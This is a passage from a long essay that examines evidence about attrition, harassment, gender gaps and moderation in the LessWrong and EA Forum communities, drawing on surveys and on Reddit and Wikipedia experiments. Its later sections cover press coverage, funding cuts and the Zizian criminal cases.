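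The real average has barely changed, from 7.26 in 2020 to 7.16 in 2022 and 7.11 in 2024. It could have stayed level because members' feelings did not change, or because unhappy people left about as fast as others became unhappy. New arrivals also raise the average, since they tend to be enthusiastic. People who first got involved in 2024 averaged 7.55, compared with 6.25 for those involved since before 2010.

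The longest-standing members are the least satisfied, which is the opposite of what survivorship bias alone would produce. If unhappy people left and nothing else changed, these members would be the most satisfied, because the unhappy ones among them have had the most time to leave. Either people grow disenchanted over the years without leaving, or the earliest members were harder to please from the start. In the first case, satisfaction among early members may have fallen further than the survey shows, because some of the most disappointed have probably stopped answering.

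The gender figures are similarly ambiguous. Women make up a larger share of recent joiners than of earlier ones, which could mean that the movement now recruits more women or that women leave faster. Suppose that 30 women and 70 men join every year, and that after ten years half the women and 30% of the men have left. The group that joined ten years ago now has 15 women and 49 men, so it is 23% female, while the newest group is 30% female. A survey would find a larger share of women among recent joiners even though recruitment had not changed.

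Following the same people over time is a better way to tell these apart. Rethink Priorities did this by political view after a commenter suggested that scandals had driven left-wing members away. It matched its 2022 and 2024 respondents using logins and email addresses. About three-quarters of the 2022 respondents did not reappear, including 77% of those on the left, 73% on the centre left and 74% in the centre. The figures for the centre right and right were 85% and 83%, but those groups had only 61 and 18 members.

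These results are evidence against an exodus of left-wing members. More than a quarter of the left-wing respondents who answered again had moved to the centre left, which could account for most of the fall in the left's share. The three-quarters who did not reappear may have quit the movement, ignored the survey or changed email address, so that figure is not an estimate of how many quit. The political groups can still be compared if the other two reasons apply about equally to each. The same comparison by gender would help show whether women leave faster than men.

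### Complaints a year after FTX

Rethink Priorities ran a smaller survey between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024. The 398 respondents had an average satisfaction of 6.77, compared with 6.99 soon after FTX collapsed in late 2022. Everyone, including people who were mostly content, could give reasons for being dissatisfied, and 304 did. Analysts sorted these written answers into categories, and a single answer could count in several.

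Diversity and inclusion came up most often, in 38% of the answers. This category covered racism, sexism, the small number of women or of people from outside Britain and the United States, and how the community had responded to these problems. It also included the roughly 2% of respondents who thought the movement paid too much attention to them. Among complaints that people called very important, the choice of causes was the most common (22%), followed by leadership (20%), diversity (19%), scandals (18%) and too much focus on AI and the long-term future (16%). Harassment scandals were named as very important by 3%, and Nonlinear by 1%.

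The 38% is probably too high for the membership as a whole. Some respondents came through an EA Forum post, *Announcing Surveys on Community Health, Causes, and Harassment* (Moss, 2023), which also invited readers to take a separate survey on harassment. People interested in that subject had more reason to click, and respondents who did not come from the survey's mailing list did raise diversity more often.

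About 31% of respondents had stopped referring to "EA" but still promoted its projects or ideas, and 15% had temporarily stopped promoting it. Fewer had stopped using online EA spaces (6.8%, or about 27 people), going to events (5.5%) or donating (2.5%). The figure for online spaces is almost certainly too low because, apart from the mailing list, the main place to find the survey was an online EA space.

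The survey also shows a problem with asking people why they changed. Some respondents had rated their satisfaction in late 2022, averaging 7.4. A year later, they recalled their satisfaction just after the collapse as 6.9 on average. Rethink Priorities suggested that they were remembering a slightly later and worse moment, when more had come out about the fraud. People who explain in 2024 why they lost interest in 2022 may be describing how they felt at a different time.

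### What the EA Forum's users report

The EA Forum team surveyed the forum's users in August 2023, received 609 valid responses, and used the results partly to estimate its own impact. Sarah (2024), a team member, published the figures after the colleague who analysed them had left.

The survey asked how the forum had affected people's chances of staying involved in effective altruism, from 1 ("greatly reduced") through 4 ("no impact") to 7 ("greatly increased"). Daily users averaged 4.9 and people who came once or twice a month averaged 4.3. Men averaged 4.6 and others 4.5, so the forum seemed to have nearly the same modest effect on people still using it, whatever their gender. Users who had posted or commented averaged 4.5, slightly below the 4.8 of those who had only read. Taking part may expose people to unpleasant replies, or those who post may already have been committed and had less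 room to become more so.

The sample leaned heavily towards insiders. Nearly 79% described their engagement with effective altruism as considerable or high, compared with 49% in the EA Survey. Rethink Priorities tried to correct for this by weighting, which counts some people's answers more than others'. For example, if a group makes up half of a forum's users but a quarter of the sample, each respondent from that group counts double. Weighting helps when respondents resemble the people in their group who didn't respond, but it can't recover the opinion of someone who had stopped visiting because of a hostile thread.

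The forum also affects careers. Among users who had posted, 20.5% had applied for a job because of the forum, compared with 14.8% of people who had neither posted nor commented. The figures for receiving an offer were 6.8% and 2.6%. Posting may have helped, but ambitious people may also be more likely to post. One respondent read people's posting histories when evaluating them for grants. Another wrote a post to support a job application, which failed, but a different organisation saw the post and eventually hired them.

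### Routes into the field

Recruitment looks different in surveys of LessWrong readers than in Open Philanthropy's survey of people already doing promising work. In the 2024 LessWrong census, 22% of respondents had found the site through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, 17% through Alexander's blogs and 13% through a friend. Among those who had arrived within the past year, the blogs and the fan fiction were about equally common routes. Roughly 24% of respondents considered themselves part of the AI alignment community, and 13% had found a job or an employee through LessWrong.

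In the 2022 EA Survey, 36% of highly engaged respondents said the online community was an important factor in getting them involved in effective altruism.

In 2024, AE Studio, a technology company, surveyed alignment researchers and, separately, the wider EA community. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (Berg, 2024) reports about 375 respondents in total. A critic expected them to be less involved than average, because busy researchers would not spend the time. The surveyors replied that they had given $40 to charity for each 15-minute response, or $160 an hour. A donation may attract people who care about charity, but it offers little to someone who has lost interest in the movement.

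### Harassment

CEA's Community Health team has tried to find out how women and gender minorities experience effective altruism. Catherine (2023), in *Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women*, described a project to combine survey data, event feedback and reports to the team. She did not know how bad the team would find things to be. One reader asked CEA to hire an outside firm instead. Another thought the team's website presented harassment as bad mainly because it affected the movement's work, and warned that this could discourage reporting.

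The team then conducted about 40 interviews. A member later said that the team had written a long internal document and sent recommendations to organisations and local groups, but that "bureaucratic reasons" had kept a public version from appearing. CEA also commissioned the harassment survey that Rethink Priorities opened in December 2023. Anyone with the link could respond, so even the full results could not give a reliable rate of harassment. People who have experienced harassment have more reason to spend half an hour on such a form, but those who left because of harassment may never see the form.

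Without a published rate, people have argued from counts of complaints. *EA sexual harassment*, an EA Forum post from May 2026, questions the common belief that the movement is unusually bad. It starts from about 19 cases of interpersonal harm that CEA's team handled in 2021 and classes three to six of them as clearly involving sexual misconduct. For a community of 4,700 to 10,000 people, that is 0.03% to 0.13% a year. At Harvard, Stanford and MIT, the rate is roughly 0.6% to 2% for disclosures and about 0.09% to 0.17% for formal investigations.

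This comparison is weak because a student can take almost any incident to the university, whereas an effective altruist may go to an employer, a local organiser or nobody. The number of reports can also be misleading. The author gives the example of Durham University, which rose to near the top of British universities for reported sexual assaults after it made reporting easier. It looked worse, although it may have been no more dangerous than before.

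One woman replied that men had flirted with her or otherwise behaved inappropriately at more than half of the roughly ten EA conferences she had attended, but never, as far as she could recall, at about 20 other professional conferences. She had reported none of it, so a count of complaints would miss these incidents. Each one felt minor, and she often could not tell what the rules were because effective altruism is both a profession and a social scene. Another commenter, who works in Washington, said that behaviour there was much worse and that CEA's events staff were unusually quick to help. Both could compare EA with other settings, but two accounts cannot show how common such experiences are.

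A survey of Slate Star Codex readers measured harassment without relying on complaints. Among women who identified as effective altruists, 18% said they had ever been sexually harassed at work, compared with 20% of the other women. Outside work, the figures were 57% and 61%. These answers don't support the idea that women in the movement have had unusually bad experiences. But they cover women's whole lives, including the years before they joined, and the survey missed anyone who had stopped reading the blog after a bad experience in the community. The commenter who quoted the results doubted that they supported a conclusion either way.

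### Where the gender gap comes from

Men outnumber women by more than two to one in the EA Survey and by about seven to one in LessWrong's 2024 census. The forums' culture may put women off. The gap may also exist because many of the forums' readers work in computing and mathematics, where men also outnumber women.

In LessWrong's 2024 census, 58% of respondents worked or studied in computing, including AI. Suppose women make up a fifth of people in computing and a third of people in the other fields that LessWrong readers come from. If the site attracted men and women equally from every field, about 26% of its readers would be women. In the census, under 12% of respondents were women. On these assumptions, the mix of occupations explains part of the gap but leaves a good deal unexplained. Hostile comments are one possible reason for the rest, but women may also have been less likely to come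 across the site, less interested in its subjects or less willing to complete the census.

The gender gap also varies within effective altruism. In 2024, women and non-binary people made up 36.9% of respondents who worked at EA organisations, compared with 29.1% of other respondents. This seems to count against the idea that the movement's culture drives women away everywhere, since one might then expect to find the fewest women where people are most involved. But men were more likely to choose research and women more likely to choose communications or community building, so an organisation can have a fairly balanced staff overall and still have a very male research team.

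AI research has similar problems outside these communities. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025), a pilot survey of 1,260 people working in AI at companies and universities, found that members of underrepresented groups had worse experiences at work. A woman who leaves AI safety for another part of AI may be treated much the same way there. The survey did not compare AI safety with the rest of the field, so it can't show whether the forums add to the problem.

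*Why do EA events attract more men than women?* reports on two focus groups held in London in 2018, one with four men and the other with three women, including the organiser. Both groups mentioned feeling ill-informed or not clever enough, and the women put more emphasis on how much time events took. The women had occasionally experienced harassment and disliked hearing anti-feminist views, but said that drawbacks specific to women were not a major factor in whether they came. All seven people attended regularly, so the groups would not have included women who stayed away because of those drawbacks.

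A forum could learn more by asking new users for their gender when they register and checking who is still active a year later. If women made up 15% of new users and 15% of those still active after a year, the gap would have arisen before anyone joined. If their share fell to 8%, women would be leaving at a higher rate than men after registering, and the forum could check whether those who left had received harsher replies.

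## Experiments and large datasets from other online communities

Surveys show who stayed in a community and how they feel, but rarely whether a rule or a hostile comment changed anyone's behavior. To measure that, researchers compare similar people or discussions that differ in one respect, ideally one assigned at random. LessWrong's moderators have called rate limits an experiment, but they apply them to users whose comments were poorly received, so limited and unlimited users differ from the start. Researchers have made better comparisons on Reddit and Wikipedia, where communities are much larger and rudeness is usually easier to recognize.

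### Whether visible rules put newcomers off

Moderators often worry that a prominent list of rules will scare people away. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) reports a test of this on r/science, a Reddit board with 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 volunteer moderators. For 29 days, Matias's software put a notice at the top of randomly chosen discussions. According to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, the notice welcomed readers and warned that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic comments and medical advice. The moderators hid the notices from themselves so that they would judge all comments alike. The experiment covered 2,190 discussions of journal articles and 18,264 comments from newcomers.

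On average, the notice increased newcomers' comments by 70% and made each one about 8 percentage points more likely to follow the rules, up from roughly 52%. Suppose a discussion would have drawn 100 comments from newcomers, of which moderators would keep 52 and remove 48. With the notice, it would draw 170, of which they would keep about 103 and remove about 67, so the board would gain about 51 acceptable comments but moderators would have about 19 more to remove.

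Matias could observe only people who commented, so he can't say whether the r/science notice improved people's behaviour or attracted better-behaved people. Either effect would help a forum that wants new members. But a ban on jokes is easy to understand, whereas LessWrong expects newcomers to know the earlier arguments about AI, which takes hours of reading. A notice stating that expectation might put people off. The r/science notice also wouldn't have restrained a persistent critic, who can question an author for weeks without joking, swearing or leaving the subject.

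Reminders to be civil seem to achieve less where people are already polite. *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* (Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) describes an experiment in which 520 Americans, randomly assigned to six private Reddit groups, discussed politics for four weeks. The researchers reminded two groups to stay civil, paid members of two others $2 for each day they commented, and left the last two alone. Payment spread participation a little more evenly. The reminders had no detectable effect on participation or toxicity, but comments in all the groups were already mild, and the researchers did not punish anyone for ignoring the reminders. With only two groups per condition, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro,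 2024) reports a larger test, in which 4,081 people saw a simulated news feed with one of seven messages encouraging civility. None of the messages significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content. The EA Forum already asks its users to be kind, so more reminders would probably change little.

In the political experiment, members who never commented rated the discussions as more toxic and less respectful than other members did, although the discussions were civil by most standards. Some participants felt "intimidated by the sophistication" of what others wrote, much like the EA Forum user who compared their own ideas with those of paid researchers. Among members who commented, those who saw more toxicity wrote more. If the same is true of LessWrong, its most active users are poor judges of how the site feels to people who only read it.

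The phrasing of rules may also matter. In *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) collected 67,545 rules from archived home pages of 5,225 Reddit communities. They used language models to classify the rules and to label 3.8 million posts and comments about moderators as positive, neutral or negative. Members spoke better of moderators in communities that told people what to do ("Be nice") and worse in communities that told them what not to do ("Don't be mean"), even after the researchers adjusted for community size and topic. When a community added a rule, the share of positive remarks rose by 0.6 percentage points and the share of negative ones fell by 0.8, but opinion returned to its earlier level after about six months.

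The wording may not be the cause, because a community with a lot of insults is more likely both to write prohibitions and to resent its moderators. Kiene, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities*, interviewed 40 community leaders and found that they also adopt rules to show outsiders what kind of place they run. A forum could still try positive wording with little effort. A persistent questioner would know how to follow "Say what answer would satisfy you" but would have to guess how to follow "don't wear authors out." Positive wording would not settle the disagreement between Habryka and Achmiz, who understood each other's standards well enough and rejected them.

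### Advice before posting and answers afterwards

Newcomers to LessWrong usually learn what is wrong with a first post after they have written it. Reddit built a tool, Post Guidance, that flags problems while users are still typing. A moderator specifies a pattern, where to look for it, and what happens if the draft contains or lacks it. On r/AskReddit, for example, every title must end with a question mark, and if one doesn't, the tool shows a message and blocks the post until the user fixes it.

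Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2025), in *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, tested the tool over 63 days in 2023. Two of the four authors worked at Reddit at the time. Whenever someone using a desktop computer began a post in one of 33 subreddits, the software randomly decided whether that person would have the tool, then followed them for 28 days. The 97,616 users split almost evenly between the two groups:

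| Stage | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Posts started | 85,421 | 80,593 |
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Posts that stayed up | 23,268 | 24,527 |

Users with the tool submitted 13% fewer posts, but the number that survived moderation was 5.8% higher (plausible range 0.6% to 11.2%). Their posts also drew more comments and upvotes, and newcomers benefited about as much as regulars. Reddit's automatic filter removed 35% fewer of their contributions. Human moderators removed about as many as before, perhaps because some users learned which word had triggered a rule and disguised it to get past the filter. Users with the tool were no more active in the community afterwards.

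A tool like this could catch a first post that is too short or has no introduction, if moderators can write the requirement as a pattern. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that "Be kind" cannot be written that way. A language model could assess kindness better, but if it were given only the draft, it could not detect that one polite question followed 20 others. Critics could also learn to rephrase, as the Reddit users did with forbidden words.

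Records like the experiment's would be useful to a forum even without the tool, because they include posts that people started but abandoned, which never appear in public. Authors who abandon a draft because they dread the comments would show up in these records, and the forum could ask them why they stopped.

Answering newcomers' questions may help a little too. English Wikipedia gives each new account a volunteer mentor, but about a quarter of the questions sent to mentors get no reply. In *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship*, Zhou, Chen and Budak (2026) used the first questions of 34,073 newcomers to compare those who got a reply with similar newcomers who didn't. Of those who got a reply, 22% edited an article in the next two weeks, compared with an estimated 20% if nobody had replied. The gain was 3.4 percentage points for questions about rules and norms, but the researchers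 detected no gain for people who didn't know what to work on. Replies were not assigned at random, and the overall estimate falls by about half if the two weeks start at the same moment for both groups.

LessWrong's moderators, who can't promise to answer rejected authors, might therefore do best to answer those who ask about a specific rule. Thanking people may encourage participation more than answering them does. Zhou and colleagues cite a randomised experiment on German Wikipedia in which 42% of newcomers given a symbolic award edited in the next month, compared with 35% of those not given one.

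### Hostile comments and lost editors on Wikipedia

The largest study of whether hostility drives volunteers away is *Toxic comments reduce the activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* (Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier, 2023). It covers all 57 million comments on the personal discussion pages of 8.5 million editors across six language editions. The researchers scored the comments with Perspective, a widely used Google toxicity classifier that rates text from 0 to 1 for qualities such as insult, threat and profanity. They counted a comment as toxic if it scored at least 0.8 on any of these, meaning about eight in ten human raters would be expected to see that quality in it.

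For each editor who received a toxic comment, the researchers counted the days with at least one edit in the 100 days before the comment and the 100 days after. Editors tend to receive comments when they are busy, so some decline is normal after any comment. To allow for this, the researchers compared these editors with equally active ones who had received an ordinary comment. If the first group fell from 20 active days to 17 and the comparison group fell from 20 to 18, they would attribute a loss of one day to the toxic comment.

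The actual loss was 1.2 days on English Wikipedia and ranged from 0.3 days in the Italian edition to 1.9 in the French. These small averages combine many editors who carried on as usual with a few who quit. But more than 80,000 editors of the English edition had received at least one toxic comment, so the total loss was about 265 years of active days. Editors were also more likely to leave for good after a toxic comment, whatever their experience. Newcomers are the least attached to the site. About 47% of people who edit English Wikipedia once never edit again, whereas only 0.7% of those who reach 100 edits stop there.

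The researchers also simulated 1,000 new editors. About 200 became long-term contributors when nobody received toxic comments, and almost none did when every edit received a toxic comment. No real community is that toxic, so the simulation shows how small losses add up but doesn't predict what will happen to Wikipedia.

Part of the measured loss may come from the quarrel that led to the comment. Editors who receive abuse have often just had their work undone, and earlier research found that this alone drives newcomers away. Matching editors by past activity doesn't control for this. Harsher comments were followed by larger losses, as one would expect if the comments caused them, but harsher comments probably also come from worse quarrels.

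A comment on an editor's page resembles a comment under an author's post, since both address one person in front of others. The finding makes it more plausible that LessWrong lost some authors because of hostile replies, but it is much weaker evidence about the effects of replies that aren't openly hostile.

### What classifiers miss

Some of the sample comments that Smirnov and colleagues published show how rude a person can be before reaching their cutoff:

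| What the commenter did | Score | Counted as toxic? |
|---|---|---|
| Grumbled about having to fix "other people's screw-ups" | 0.35 | No |
| Accused the editor of trashing Wikipedia | 0.49 | No |
| Called the editor a hypocrite who only wanted to troll | 0.62 | No |
| Threatened to work the system and force the editor out | 0.72 | No |
| Insulted the editor's intelligence, with obscenities | 0.83 | Yes |

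Most people would find the threat in the fourth row more alarming than a swear word. Since the comparison group could include people who received comments like this, the study may understate the harm hostility does. The researchers tried lower cutoffs on English Wikipedia and still found a loss at every cutoff above 0.3. But a low cutoff includes the worst comments as well as the mild ones, so these results don't isolate the effect of mild rudeness.

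A two-word request for examples, or two quotations followed by "Hm.", would probably score lower than anything in the table. The classifier also scores each comment separately, whereas the complaint about Achmiz concerned the combined effect of individually tolerable comments. LessWrong could have a very low toxicity score whether or not relentless questioning was driving authors away, so the score can't help decide between Habryka and Davis.

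People's own ratings of toxicity differed from the classifier's. In the political discussion groups, the correlation between a group's average classifier score and its members' ratings was only 0.15. It was bound to be fairly low because everyone in a group shared one score, but people reading the same discussion still disagreed a good deal about how hostile it was.

Classifiers are better suited to detecting open insults, which are common in some online arguments about AI. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label posts written in 25 subreddits between November 2022 and June 2026. In the 21 communities devoted to opposing, defending or debating AI, 30.0% of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4% in four general boards, including r/ChatGPT. The pro-AI communities had a higher rate than the anti-AI ones (35.6% against 29.1%), but the difference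 could be due to chance. Two-thirds of the toxic posts in the pro-AI communities attacked people who oppose AI, while a similar share in the general boards attacked AI systems and companies.

These figures are weak evidence about AI safety forums. Most of the 21 communities argue about AI-generated art and low-quality AI content, and the one closest to AI safety, r/AIDangers, supplied about 2% of the posts. The researchers left out comments, where most of the arguments about Achmiz took place. They also left out posts marked as deleted or removed, so a strictly moderated community would look less toxic than the posts people had submitted to it. Their definition of toxicity excluded strong criticism of AI companies unless it was rude. The three experienced annotators agreed fairly well on toxicity, but they would probably agree less often about whether a polite question concealed contempt.

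When a new image generator set off a controversy in March 2025, posts in the 21 communities more than doubled, but the share that was toxic stayed between 28% and 32%. A rush of new posts need not make a forum ruder. This is relevant to the fear of newcomers on LessWrong, although its moderators worried mainly that newcomers would reason badly.

### After a mass ban

In June 2020 Reddit closed about 2,000 communities for promoting hatred, in what became known as the Great Ban. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024) compares what nearly 17,000 regular commenters from the 15 most popular of these communities wrote elsewhere on Reddit in the seven months before and the seven months after the ban. About 15.6% stopped commenting on Reddit altogether. Those who stayed became 6.6% less toxic on average. But for 5% of users, the toxicity score rose by more than 0.1, over 70% of the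 typical score before the ban.

The study had no comparison group, so some of these changes might have happened anyway. *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) added a comparison group of about 17,000 users from three large boards that Reddit had left open. Only about 2% of them stopped commenting, so the ban probably explains most of the departures. With the comparison group included, the estimated fall in toxicity shrank to 4.1%. The comparison matters even more for the amount people wrote. Members of the closed communities posted 32% fewer comments elsewhere on Reddit after the ban, but the comparison group posted 28% fewer, so most of that drop may have had other causes.

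People who left Reddit had been more toxic than those who stayed. Cima and colleagues cite research on earlier bans in which people who moved to new sites became less active overall, but some became more toxic and more radical.

Closing 2,000 communities for hatred is very different from banning one courteous critic for three years. The LessWrong users most comparable to members of the closed communities would be his sympathisers, such as the user who closed their account in protest and Davis, who now posts there less. If they react as the Reddit users did, most will stay and hardly change, and a few will become angrier. The studies followed members of the closed communities and did not measure whether other Reddit users felt freer to write once those members had gone, which is the benefit Habryka expected from the LessWrong ban.

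### An experiment a small forum could run

LessWrong could study the effects of its automatic rate limits using records it already has. Under these limits, a single downvote can move a user from one comment an hour to one a day. Users just above and just below that threshold should be similar in other ways, so researchers could compare how active the two groups are three months later. They would need to watch for users who know the threshold and write harmless comments to stay above it. The comparison would show how the stricter limit affects the users under it, but not whether anyone else benefits.

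To find that out, a forum could test the limit of three comments per post per week that moderators placed on Achmiz in 2023. It would apply to every commenter except the post's author, but only under posts by a randomly chosen half of the authors who volunteer. The software would only count comments, so nobody would have to decide who was being contemptuous. A critic with more to say could write a separate post. The forum should also invite authors who have stopped writing, because a trial limited to current authors would leave out the people relentless criticism had already driven away.

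The main outcome would be whether an author publishes again within six months. The forum should assign authors, rather than individual posts, to groups, since a bad experience under one post can discourage an author from writing the next. The forum could also count abandoned drafts and survey readers who never comment. To test whether criticism still worked, outside specialists could compare how many errors commenters caught in each group's posts, without knowing which group a post came from.

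The trial would have to be fairly large. If 60% of authors normally publish again within six months, the forum would need about 350 authors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70%, and nearly 1,500 in each to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 65%. With 50 in each group, finding no difference would be very weak evidence of no effect. The EA Forum uses much of the same software and could join the trial to provide more authors.

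Critics might respond to the limit by spending more time on authors it doesn't protect. Those authors would then face more questions than usual and might write less, which would make the limit look better than it is. Researchers could check for this by counting each critic's comments on unprotected authors' posts before and during the trial.

If protected authors wrote more and commenters still caught as many errors, the forum could adopt the limit for everyone and would have less reason to ban persistent critics. If commenters caught fewer errors, the forum would at least know how many more went uncaught in exchange for the additional posts.

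## Press, funders and the field's reputation

A trial of comment limits would show what a forum's own members gain and lose. Many other people hear about these communities only when something goes wrong, through a newspaper, a court report or an angry essay. They include donors, politicians and possible recruits, but moderators can't control what they read.

### Slate Star Codex and The New York Times

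In June 2020 Scott Alexander deleted Slate Star Codex and left a note in its place. Cade Metz, a technology reporter at The New York Times, was writing about the blog and planned to print Alexander's surname, which Alexander did not use there. Alexander, a psychiatrist, thought treatment would suffer if patients could easily find his opinions, and he had already faced harassment over the culture-war thread. According to Alexander, Metz expected the article to be mostly favourable but said the newspaper's policy required real names.

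Thousands of people signed a petition asking the newspaper to leave the name out, because they thought publishing it would tell readers little and might seriously harm Alexander. The case for publishing was that Alexander had a large and influential readership, and journalists don't normally let influential people decide how much the public may know about them. Alexander admitted that determined readers could already find the name, so the dispute was about how easy it should be to find.

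Alexander ended the dispute over his name in January 2021 by publishing it himself. By then he had left his job, was setting up his own practice and had started Astral Codex Ten. Metz's article, *Silicon Valley's Safe Space*, came out the next month. It treated the blog as a guide to how people in the technology industry think, and described both the rationalists' fear of AI and their willingness to discuss race and sex differences. Metz wrote that Alexander had aligned himself in one post with Charles Murray, and identified Murray by his claims about race and IQ. Alexander replied that he had been agreeing with Murray about poverty.

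The post is about poverty, though most newspaper readers would have guessed a different subject. Metz's broader description was harder to rebut because Alexander had publicly defended discussing taboo subjects.

The episode caused no obvious direct loss to AI safety, and Alexander's new blog has kept a large audience. The dispute probably did more damage to relations with journalists, because rationalists could now point to a reporter who had promised a friendly article and written a critical one. Refusing interviews is an understandable response, but it leaves reporters with mostly the community's critics to quote.

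### Manifest and Dustin Moskovitz's money

People connected with Manifold, a company whose users bet on future events, held the Manifest conference at Lighthaven in June 2024. The guests included Richard Hanania, a political writer who had contributed to white nationalist websites under a pseudonym years earlier and has since disowned that work. A week after the conference, The Guardian reported that several speakers had promoted eugenics or claims about race and intelligence. The same article reported that the managers of FTX's bankruptcy wanted about $5 million back from the organisation that ran Lighthaven.

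The organisers replied that they had invited people who were interested in forecasting or interesting to talk to, and that inviting someone did not mean endorsing their other opinions. Attendees disagreed on the EA Forum about how much race had come up. Some reported far more enthusiasm for the subject than they had expected, while others said they had hardly heard it mentioned in three days.

Both experiences are possible at a conference with many parallel conversations. But the guest list also affects who buys a ticket. People who find the subject demeaning may stay at home, while people whom few other conferences would welcome may travel a long way to attend. A few controversial speakers can therefore increase the share of sympathetic attendees the following year, even if the organisers don't intend this.

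Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was for years the largest donor to AI safety work. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, give through a foundation called Good Ventures, which supplied most of the money that Open Philanthropy distributed. Good Ventures later announced that it would stop funding several areas, including support for the rationalist community.

Moskovitz wrote in comments on the EA Forum that "PR risk" described his concern too narrowly, because controversial grants also used up energy, attention and political influence, which he had less of than money. Accepting people with fringe opinions, so long as they were right about some unpopular point, had come to seem like a purity test to him. He did not want to follow the rationalists in this, and preferred to spend his effort on the unpopular views he considered most important. He declined to list the decisions in detail because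 he expected people to use any further information to attack them.

Manifest probably did not trigger the cuts, although many forum users thought it did and the timing fits. A foundation is unlikely to review and drop several areas within days of a conference, and the cuts also reached subjects unrelated to race, such as the possible sentience of AI systems. Moskovitz described a discomfort that had built up over time. His reasons also go beyond reputation. A donor who dislikes a grantee's associates might withdraw even without press coverage.

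Lightcone's loss of a major funder is the clearest financial cost in the record. By June 2026 its appeal had raised only about $57,000 more than the level at which Habryka had expected to close the organisation. Other grantees may have changed their behaviour, since someone who depends on a donor, and does not know exactly which associations the donor objects to, has a reason to avoid any that might be a problem. Such caution would make the field look more respectable, but it might also make its members less willing to say in public whom they talk to and what they think.

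### The Zizians

The most damaging stories are about a group that the community's institutions had already excluded. WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* describes young, highly intelligent computer scientists who appear to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI. Outsiders named them Zizians after Ziz LaSota, a blogger and LessWrong reader. LaSota rejects the name. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, her lawyers told the court that she denies forming a cult with her friends.

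LaSota moved to the San Francisco Bay Area hoping to join the effective altruists and rationalists. She developed a theory that the two halves of a person's brain can have different genders and conflicting values. She and her associates later turned against MIRI and CFAR, accusing them of discriminating against trans women, misusing donations and ignoring animal welfare.

Anna Salamon of CFAR tried to keep LaSota out of a fellowship because of LaSota's strange beliefs and behaviour at earlier events, but a committee overruled her. CFAR stopped inviting LaSota after more of its staff raised concerns. An anonymous rationalist also warned others publicly, blaming a sleep-deprivation practice in LaSota's group for a member's suicide in 2018. In 2019 police arrested LaSota and several others at a protest against a CFAR event.

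The first violent death came three years after that protest. News reports usually mention six deaths, but two of the dead were associates of the group whom other people shot. Curtis Lind, a California landlord in a dispute with his tenants over rent, shot Emma Borhanian during what he described as an attack on him with knives and a sword. Ophelia Bauckholt died in a shootout with border agents in Vermont. The cases stand as follows:

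| Death | Charges | State of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian, November 2022 | Murder, against two of Lind's alleged attackers, on the theory that their attack caused her death | Trial due in January 2027 |
| Richard and Rita Zajko, December 2022 | Murder and conspiracy, against their daughter Michelle | Charged in June 2026; she had earlier denied killing them |
| Curtis Lind, January 2025 | Murder, against a data scientist of 22 | Prosecutors allege a plan to stop Lind from testifying |
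| David Maland, a border agent, January 2025 | Murder, against Teresa Youngblut | Not guilty plea; prosecutors seek the death penalty |
| Ophelia Bauckholt, January 2025 | None for her death | She died in the shootout that killed Maland |

The case against Michelle Zajko over her parents' deaths appears to be circumstantial. VTDigger's *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont* (2026) quotes the Pennsylvania prosecutor, Tanner Rouse, as saying, "We don't have a smoking gun." He believes she was in the house and arranged the deaths, but does not know who helped her or whether she fired the shots. A neighbour's camera recorded a car arriving late on New Year's Eve and a high-pitched voice that seemed to shout "Mom". More than a year before the charges, Zajko wrote in a 20-page statement from a Maryland jail, "I did not murder my parents," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's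 *Ex-Delco woman linked to extremist group denies killing her parents* (2025). She is separately charged in federal court with lying to buy guns, one of which, prosecutors say, Youngblut used in Vermont.

A hearing in Youngblut's case in September 2026, about the evidence each side must share, was the first in more than a year. When the U.S. Department of Justice announced that it would seek the death penalty, it also said that an indictment is only an allegation.

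LaSota herself faces lesser charges. Maryland accuses her of trespassing and illegally possessing guns and drugs, and federal prosecutors accuse her of possessing a gun while a fugitive. She is also accused of obstructing the investigation into the Zajkos' deaths. In June the Maryland cases were still on hold because a judge had ordered an assessment of her fitness to stand trial. In November, Fenton (2026) reported in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* that LaSota would represent herself on the federal gun charge.

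CFAR's exclusion of LaSota may have protected people at its events, and it limited her access to recruits. One employee said LaSota had sought out isolated and vulnerable trans women. But exclusion could not protect a landlord who had probably never heard of CFAR. It may also have removed some restraint on her group, if Yudkowsky's 2007 argument about departing doubters applies to a small group that separates from a larger one. Bauckholt and Youngblut had both cut off their friends months before the shootout. Still, it is hard to see what else an event organiser could have done. Continuing to invite LaSota would have exposed more people to her ideas, and nobody has shown that it would have moderated those ideas.

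VTDigger calls the group an offshoot of the rationalist movement. This is accurate about where its members met, but readers may not learn from it that the movement's institutions had shut LaSota out, or that the group had protested against them. WHYY counted seven defendants, while Habryka guesses that at least 3,000 people take an active part in LessWrong. Seven is less than 0.25% of that number, but people who have heard of no other rationalists will base their opinion of the movement on the defendants.

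The man accused of killing Lind dictated to reporters a statement addressed to Yudkowsky, in which he said he had once been a follower. Yudkowsky refused to read it, saying that "audience should not be a reward for crime."

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

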